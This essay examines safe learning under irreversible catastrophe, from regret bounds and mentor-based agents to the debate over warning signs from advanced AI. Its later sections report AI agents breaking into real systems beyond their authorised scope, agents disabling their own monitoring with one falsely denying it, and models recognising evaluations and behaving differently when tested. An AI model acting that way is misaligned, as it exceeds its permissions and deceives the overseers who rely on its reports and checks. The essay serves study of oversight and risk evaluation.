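In *reinforcement learning*, a computer program, called an agent, chooses actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which choices pay. Researchers grade it by its *regret*:

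regret = reward a reference policy would have earned − reward the agent earned

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than it would have under a reference policy, usually the best possible one. The usual guarantee is that average regret per round falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows. An agent can meet this guarantee and still make many mistakes. If it makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds, and each loses it at most one round's reward, it loses at most 0.1% of what it could have earned. But if each mistake also had a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving all 1,000 would be about one in 23,000.

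So the guarantee is useful only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. A program that plays video games can start again after losing. Many researchers instead assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning the agent can always get from any situation to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that such an environment contains no real danger, and work out what happens to a thorough explorer when that assumption is dropped.

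### An agent that has to try everything

Their theorem is about *asymptotically optimal* agents. In any environment a computer could simulate, such an agent eventually does about as well as anyone could from its current position. This standard is lenient enough that an agent that has fallen into a pit with no way out still meets it, because nobody could do better from there.

Even this standard is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-perfect rewards forever. They prove that an asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to do anything with a real chance of destroying it. Since even a pen can be lethal, an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before that happened.

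For the stricter of the two versions of optimality they consider, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action a few times and never tries it again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more try would bring perfect rewards forever.
3. The agent has to become optimal in that environment too, so it can't ignore the possibility and must try again.
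4. The same argument applies after every further try, so the agent repeats every available course of action without end.
5. If one of these has at least a chance *ε* of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving *k* tries is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which falls to zero as *k* grows.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

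The theorem doesn't predict how long the agent will last or imply that every learner is doomed. An agent that weighs the likely benefit of another experiment against the likely loss may sensibly stop experimenting. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. An untried action either gives 0 forever or switches from 0 to 1 at some unknown round and stays there. At the start, trying it once raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, another try would lower the expected reward to 0.46 or less, so it gives up. If the action would have started giving 1 in round 150, the agent never finds out. Anyone who refuses to take fatal risks may likewise miss something good.

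### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent that lets a mentor do its exploring. When the agent expects to learn a lot, it is more likely to hand the decision over and watch what the mentor does. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the mentor to take over. The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be brilliant, so a pilot would be suitable for flying and a surgeon for surgery. It may also be better for the mentor to act than to veto the agent's choices. An experienced pilot may never have tried some complicated and deadly manoeuvre only because it is unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it.

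Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, made survival itself the goal. By catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, including a fatal medical error. In each round *t*, the agent's payoff *μₜ* is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

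Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds minus the agent's. Total regret has to approach zero, and a small average gap per round isn't enough. If the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is 99.9% safe in each round, the average gap is only 0.1 percentage points, but after 1,000 rounds the agent has a 37% chance of having avoided catastrophe. The agent never sees its payoff, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, because in real life people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It can learn only by asking the mentor what to do.

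Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Imagine 10,000 kinds of situation, each with its own safe action, where learning the safe action for one kind doesn't help with the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 kinds unexplored. If it guesses between two actions in those situations, it will be wrong about 450,000 times. Even if each wrong guess has only a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about one in 77,000.

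The second result is more encouraging. The agent's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help can both approach zero if two conditions hold. The mentor's policy must come from a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. The danger must also change gradually between similar situations, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. In situation *x*, copying what the mentor did in another situation *x′* may change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

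L × (distance between x and x′)

where *L* is a fixed number. The agent usually follows its best guess at the mentor's policy. It asks for help at random now and then, and also whenever its situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. The random questions keep wrong guesses rare, and the distance rule makes each one less dangerous.

### When actions have lasting effects

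In that model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that also seek rewards and whose actions can permanently change their situation. In one example, an agent chooses between two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so without help no learning method can do better than guessing.

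Their definition of regret compares the agent's whole history with the one the mentor would have had from the same start, so an agent stuck in a pit can no longer achieve low regret just by acting as well as possible from there. Under much the same conditions as before, they prove that average regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question both approach zero.

However, the share of questions can fall very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the proven upper limit on this share shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)) over *T* rounds. Ignoring the formula's other factors, the limit after a million rounds is about 3% when *n* is 1 and 53% when *n* is 10. The agent must also judge perfectly how familiar a situation is, which current systems can't do. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped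 at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity would have to treat the two spots as very different, and someone would have to know about the jump to build that measure.

Plaut and colleagues note that their model also leaves out lessons from mistakes that are bad but not fatal. Someone who survives serious food poisoning may handle food more carefully afterwards.

### Declining to act

A mentor isn't always available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) replaced the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent either abstains, for a reward of zero, or follows a policy it already has, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be negative without limit. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its expected reward can't change faster than a fixed rate as situations become less familiar.

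The agent draws a boundary around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the situations into small groups and acts in each group until the results show that acting there does harm. Its average regret approaches zero, as long as the situations are drawn independently from the same source. The boundary's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, so an agent planning for a million rounds explores only twice as far as one planning for a thousand.

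Liaw and Plaut also prove that an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. If every situation is far from the familiar one, no method, however cautious, can guarantee good results, because the agent can't safely find out whether acting would help.

This model fits terminal catastrophe less well than the mentor models do. The agent learns by making mistakes inside its boundary and surviving them. As Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, any loss in their model becomes tolerable if enough rounds follow it, whereas no rounds follow human extinction.

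### Who could advise a whole civilisation?

These agents avoid disaster by using knowledge they can get without risking it, either from a mentor who already knows what is safe or from an assurance that similar situations carry similar dangers. Cohen and colleagues' agent needs only the mentor, while the guarantees from Plaut and colleagues need both. Individuals and companies can often find mentors. A student pilot, for example, learns from an instructor, who knows what to avoid partly because other pilots died doing it. No such instructor exists for an action that could kill everyone, because nobody has tried it and we know of no other civilisation to learn from.

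Natural experiments such as cosmic-ray collisions can substitute for direct feedback by showing that an action is safe, but only if something close enough to it has already happened. Scientific theory can address any action, even one without a natural precedent, but it is least reliable where nobody has tested it. The designers of Castle Bravo used the best theory of their day and still got the bomb's yield badly wrong.

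Our own past could also serve as a mentor. People have always lived without mirror bacteria, so we know we can survive without them. But for any new technology, the only policy we can learn from this mentor is to abstain. Plaut and colleagues similarly say that if no mentor is almost always safe in some application, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. A guarantee of being nearly as safe as the mentor is of little use if the mentor would cause the catastrophe too. This is a problem for relying on human specialists, because they haven't seen how the experiment turns out either.

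An essay from the Hudson Institute suggests that doomsday would be much less likely if people lived in independent colonies across the solar system. Colonists could also learn from a mistake that killed everyone on Earth, as long as it didn't reach the colonies too.

The assumption about similarity is also hard to justify for new technologies, because a small change can have a very different result. For example, adding a little more uranium to a lump can be enough to sustain a chain reaction. Physicists have a theory that lets them calculate where that threshold lies. The similarity assumption supports moving in small steps and checking the results each time, but without such a theory, ten harmless steps are little evidence of whether the next one crosses a threshold.

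### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the accident at Three Mile Island, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) argued that demanding safety in advance is itself dangerous. If nobody may act without knowing how things will turn out, he argued, nobody can do anything new. The steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because people use them and fix what breaks, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Proving that something will cause no harm is also extremely expensive, which leaves less money for dealing with dangers that nobody foresaw.

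He contrasted *anticipation*, or preventing harm in advance, with *resilience*, the capacity to recover from it. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain in an Econlib article that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, which are useful even when the harm is unexpected.

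This is a strong argument for most hazards, but it depends on somebody surviving each error. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's 1988 book, describes a society in which very many people make small ventures into the unknown, some "come to grief", and everyone else learns from it. If a venture killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn. A film gangster's threat that "your first mistake will be your last", to which Wildavsky mockingly compared the refusal of risk, is accurate for a catastrophe of that kind.

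Wildavsky knew there were exceptions. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), Wildavsky and Weiner accepted that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties they couldn't recover from. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but held that resilience is usually better. His 1979 letter also called for a balance between the two.

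It is harder to say where the exceptions begin. In his review of the book, Cato Institute's *Searching for Safety*, Martin Katzman recommends anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures aren't catastrophic, and suggests that resilience may be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones because their dangers are hard to foresee. Relying on resilience is reasonable if people can recover from the surprise, but the danger from a new technology that could kill everyone is both hard to foresee and impossible to recover from.

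In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) explain why trial and error can fail for some environmental hazards. A single trial may affect the whole planet, its damage may be irreversible, and the results can arrive very late. Persuasive evidence of the harm done by the pesticide DDT took some 25 years to accumulate, and people kept using it in the meantime. Morone and Woodhouse studied how the United States had regulated five kinds of risk, including nuclear power and genetic engineering, and found officials already using parts of a better approach. It includes adding protections at the start to limit the damage from errors, assuming the worst where knowledge is poor, and testing for problems instead of waiting for them to appear.

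This approach keeps much of what Wildavsky valued, because a test is still a trial and can still go wrong, but people try to keep the early errors small enough to survive. It works only if a small version of the technology can reveal the fault that would make the full version deadly.

Wildavsky's point that inaction has its own risks still applies. Liaw and Plaut's agent can always abstain safely, but a civilisation can't. Suppose a new technology would protect against a natural hazard that has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, but using the technology now has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Ten years of tests would cut that 1% to 0.5%. Waiting would then add about 0.1 percentage points of risk and remove 0.5, so it would be safer to wait. If the tests could remove only 0.05 points, it would be safer to go ahead at once. Nobody could learn the 1% or the 0.5% by trial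 and error, so even the decision about how long to wait depends on estimates made in advance.

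## What would count as evidence before a catastrophe from advanced AI?

Researchers can study *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system do what people intend, in today's systems, whose mistakes people survive. They disagree about whether small trials of these systems can reveal the faults that would make a much more capable version deadly.

### The first real test

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such tests can't show whether developers' methods will work on *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, divides the development of superintelligence into two periods. In the "before" period, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist its developers' attempts to correct it. In the "after" period, it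 could do so if it preferred to. Developers can test their methods safely only in the "before" period, but the methods have to work in the "after" period.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. You could make him the mock dictator of a town first, but the townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up, so his good behaviour would be a poor guide to what he would do with an army. The mock dictatorship fails one of the conditions for a good proxy, because a dangerous Bob would behave just like a harmless one.

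Developers could try to fool a weaker system into believing it could take over, then observe what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system weak enough to be fooled differs from one too capable to be fooled. They also reject the proposal to have several superintelligences police one another, partly because its first real test would come only when failure was already fatal.

They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as the designers of some space probes did, but only with a very good theory. Even such a theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's laws made very accurate predictions for centuries, and a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit was one of the few hints that they were incomplete. But anyone who relied on them to send a package to another star at close to the speed of light would have failed.

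The argument shows that success in the first period doesn't guarantee success in the second, but not that failure is likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Yudkowsky and Soares need a further reason to think this particular change is dangerous. Their main one is that a system able to take over would have an option that weaker systems lack. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98% likely.

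### Many smaller failures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a very different view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take much longer to adopt an invention than researchers need to make it. On this view, nobody will trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable with less important ones, so a system that misunderstands instructions should fail while little is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

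In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that there will be a clear line between the time before AI could kill everyone and the time after. AI's abilities have grown quickly but continuously, and different skills reach human level at different times. If AI systems become inclined to work secretly against their developers, he expects this to cause increasingly large accidents long before any system could kill everyone. Many systems would have to hide their intentions perfectly while working first as interns, then as managers and perhaps as mayors. Barak accepts that people might explain the accidents away, but he says they would then have missed many chances to correct the problem.

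In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether any major event will raise the alarm. They argue that an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, and that one that could kill everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first. They think the early failures may be small and ambiguous, and that people will get used to them.

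Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers can learn much from these failures. NASA concluded that damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line probably started the fatal Apollo 1 fire and that the pure oxygen in the cabin made it worse, so it could then fix the design. When an AI system misbehaves, they say, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

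Gradual progress doesn't fully answer their argument. One commenter on Barak's post pointed out that people would still have to apply lessons from failures they could survive to a situation in which failure would kill them. Another considered a case in which AI systems can reliably hide bad intentions at a much lower level of ability than they need to take over. People could then catch and study only the systems that are bad at hiding their intentions, which may be quite different from those that are good at it. If systems instead become able to take over before they become good at hiding, Barak's visible accidents are much more likely to come first.

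### What would change their minds?

Barak asked whether any evidence from current AI would change Yudkowsky's expectations. A commenter answered that it would help if models almost never failed safety tests, or if people fully understood GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. But the commenter said this probably wouldn't change their overall view. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that lets engineers succeed on the first try. This is a reasonable demand, but it isn't a specific observation that could prove them wrong next year.

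Narayanan and Kapoor describe their position as a world view, which makes it hard to refute with a single result, but it includes claims about speed that people can check. If governments and companies put new AI systems in charge of power grids or armies within months of inventing them, that would be strong evidence against it. A major AI disaster would also be strong evidence against it if no smaller failures of the same kind had come first.

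In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) suspected that the focus on doom was partly misguided and proposed that people reconsider it if 2028 felt basically like 2025. Valentine admits that "basically like" has no precise definition, and the events of 2026 have already made the condition less likely to hold. But setting a date in advance makes it harder to keep putting off the reassessment.

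People who agree about today's models can also disagree about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones.

### When a passed test is evidence

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and that safe models pass a certain test 99% of the time. If *u* is the chance that an unsafe model passes, then by Bayes's rule

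P(unsafe, given a pass) = 0.1*u* / (0.1*u* + 0.9 × 0.99)

| Chance that an unsafe model passes | Chance that the model is unsafe after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 90% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 99% | 10% | 10% |

In the first row, a pass is good evidence of safety. In the second, unsafe models usually recognise the test and behave well, so a pass barely changes the estimate. A fail is still strong evidence of danger, because safe models rarely fail.

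The second row shows that treating every failure as a warning and ignoring every success can be reasonable, but only for someone who expects failures to be rare. Critics sometimes complain that people worried about AI reason this way. In that row, only about 2% of models fail, and the average of the two updated estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, is the original 10%. Someone who expected frequent failures and didn't see them should become less worried.

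Repeating the test may not help much. If there is an 80% chance that an unsafe model would recognise every test and pass it, the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe can't fall below about 8%, however many tests the model passes.

Researchers have known for some time that models can recognise tests. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that simple classifiers could use the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate test prompts from prompts in real use. The classifiers also correctly classified existing safety tests, which suggests that those tests already looked artificial to the model.

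Newer models are better at recognizing evaluations but mention it less often. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who looked only for open statements of suspicion would have thought the problem was shrinking.

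In December 2026, AISI reported a still higher figure. In tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). As a worst case, suppose an unsafe model always passes when it suspects a test, and passes 20% of the time otherwise. Then

*u* = 0.96 + (0.04 × 0.2) = 0.968

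and a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only from 10% to 9.8%.

A safe model can notice tests too, so the 96% figure doesn't show that the model is unsafe. Considering that something might be a test is also different from being sure of it. To interpret the figure, we would need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If that rate is also 96%, the model can't tell the two apart, and an unsafe model that behaved well whenever it was suspicious would usually behave well in real use too. The tests would be much less informative if the rate in ordinary use were 5%.

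Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. If so, evaluators will find it increasingly hard to estimate *u*, and without that estimate they can't tell how much evidence a pass provides.

### Safe because it isn't capable enough

If tests of behaviour are weak evidence, a developer can argue instead that its models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe. This argument has been an important part of the case that Anthropic's models are safe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because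 the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed parts of it but did neither. METR says its conclusions didn't change before publication. Companies can still distort the public record by using a veto, because readers wouldn't know the unfavourable reviews existed.

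METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already discussed the limits of the models' abilities. If a particular model can't carry out an attack, that is a good reason to think it is safe, whatever its intentions. But developers are working to remove those limits. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

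Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment in the newer ones unlikely. This argument relies on a clean record, so it depends on the new models being similar to the old ones. It would be weaker if dangerous abilities or tendencies changed suddenly as models grew, or if models recognised tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report lists both possibilities among its limitations.

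A clean record is also weak evidence unless someone is looking for problems. When METR reviewed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it based its confidence partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. But in January an early version of the model had broken into a real organisation's computer systems during a test, and Anthropic found out only in August. This doesn't contradict METR's statement, because it didn't happen in public use, but it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for seven months inside a company that is trying to find such incidents.

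METR has sometimes agreed with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or any weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. In a May review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because its own tests had since shown that the model couldn't do such work in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

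### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, repeatedly did things their operators had not authorised. In one case, AISI staff testing Claude Mythos 5 asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

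Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, including the one from January, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Each model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. This makes the cases harder to interpret, because attacking a real company after mistaking it for a simulated one is a different failure from attacking it despite recognising that it is real, even though both can do the same damage.

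The apparent frequency of such incidents varies enormously with what we divide by:

| Incidents | Records searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 43 runs of AISI's test | 1 in 5 |
| 3 | About 141,000 cyber-test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

The last rate is the least useful, because a model without internet access can't break into a company's systems over the internet. The first scan in that search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Anthropic then used Claude to review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

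OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the best known, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's president made that incident a main subject of testimony to the U.S. Senate in September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien complain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that the public learned only in August, from METR's investigation, that things were much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied.

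None of these incidents came close to killing everyone. Treated as near misses, they help estimate how often agents exceed their instructions, though we can't calculate a rate from OpenAI's 19 cases without knowing how many times its agents ran. The incidents are much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could take over.

As with nuclear near misses, we also need to know what prevented something worse. If an agent stopped because it wasn't capable enough to go further, a later model may not stop. If a monitoring system caught it, that is better evidence of safety, as long as the monitoring keeps working. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence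 but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Barak had predicted visible failures, so the incidents fit his view. They count only slightly against Yudkowsky and Soares, who thought it was hard to say whether there would be major warnings. If we read this as a 50% chance of warnings and assume Barak was certain of them, the incidents favour his view by 2 to 1.

How people responded may be more informative, because Yudkowsky and Soares had described the reaction to earlier warnings as a collective shrug. This time, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI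 and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

These responses are evidence that institutions can learn from smaller failures. But most of AISI's changes strengthen the barriers around a model and don't explain why the model acted as it did.

### Thresholds set in advance

People find it harder to explain a result away if they decided beforehand what it would mean. Several leading AI developers have published safety frameworks to settle this in advance. The frameworks list abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as automating AI research or helping someone make a biological weapon, and set out what the developer will do when a model reaches each one.

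A developer needs time to measure a model and build protections, so the alarm has to go off before the model becomes dangerous. If an ability grows at a steady exponential rate,

warning level = dangerous level / 2^(time needed / doubling time)

Barak reads METR's data as showing that the length of the tasks AI can complete roughly quadruples each year, or doubles every six months. At that rate, a developer that needs nine months to prepare should set the warning at about 35% of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to three months, the warning has to come at 12.5%. But nobody knows the dangerous level, so the developer has to guess that too.

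Whether a model has crossed a warning threshold can remain open to dispute, as Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research shows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If the ability being measured doubles every six months, it would have grown by about half in that time.

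Anthropic had also updated that threshold, and another for biological and chemical weapons, since its previous risk report. A developer can have good reasons for changing a threshold, such as finding that the old one was vague or measured the wrong thing. But if it can make the change while its models are approaching the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Kent similarly complained that nobody had settled what risk from the Brookhaven collider was acceptable before calculating it. The thresholds would be more credible if an outside body had to approve any change.

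Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks talk of verifying companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants companies and independent investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence. Other scientists could then check the conclusions and see which evaluators were doing a poor job.

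### Waiting for proof

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepared for governments, describes an *evidence dilemma*: AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may commit themselves to rules that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

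For a terminal catastrophe, conclusive proof of danger would come too late to use. Restricting AI only once someone has proved that it is dangerous, as some people recommend, therefore amounts to deciding not to act. It also ignores how much is at stake. A precaution that would reliably prevent a loss 1,000 times as large as its own cost is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.1%. People buy smoke alarms for the same reason, without being 95% sure that their house will catch fire.

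The opposite mistake is to accept any warning if the imagined loss is large enough. If the loss is a billion times the cost of the precaution, even a one in a billion chance would justify acting, and people can invent any number of disasters that large. The problem is worse if no observation could count against the warning. A bank clerk who has stolen nothing in ten years could be honest or could be a very patient thief, but a manager who therefore treats every clerk as a thief has stopped using evidence. The manager at least has records of how many clerks turned out to be thieves, while we have no such records for superintelligent AI.

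The reply about unfalsifiable warnings is therefore a good reason to demand better warnings, but not to demand proof of catastrophe. Someone who wants restrictions should say what they expect to see in the next year or two that a sceptic doesn't. A sceptic who wants more evidence should say what would be enough, short of a catastrophe.

AISI made one such warning in May 2026, when it predicted that people's ability to oversee AI systems was likely to erode unless someone intervened. It then tracked the properties that make a model easy to monitor in the new models it tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than anticipated. If they had held steady or improved from one model to the next, that would have counted against the warning, so it could be tested without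 waiting for a catastrophe.
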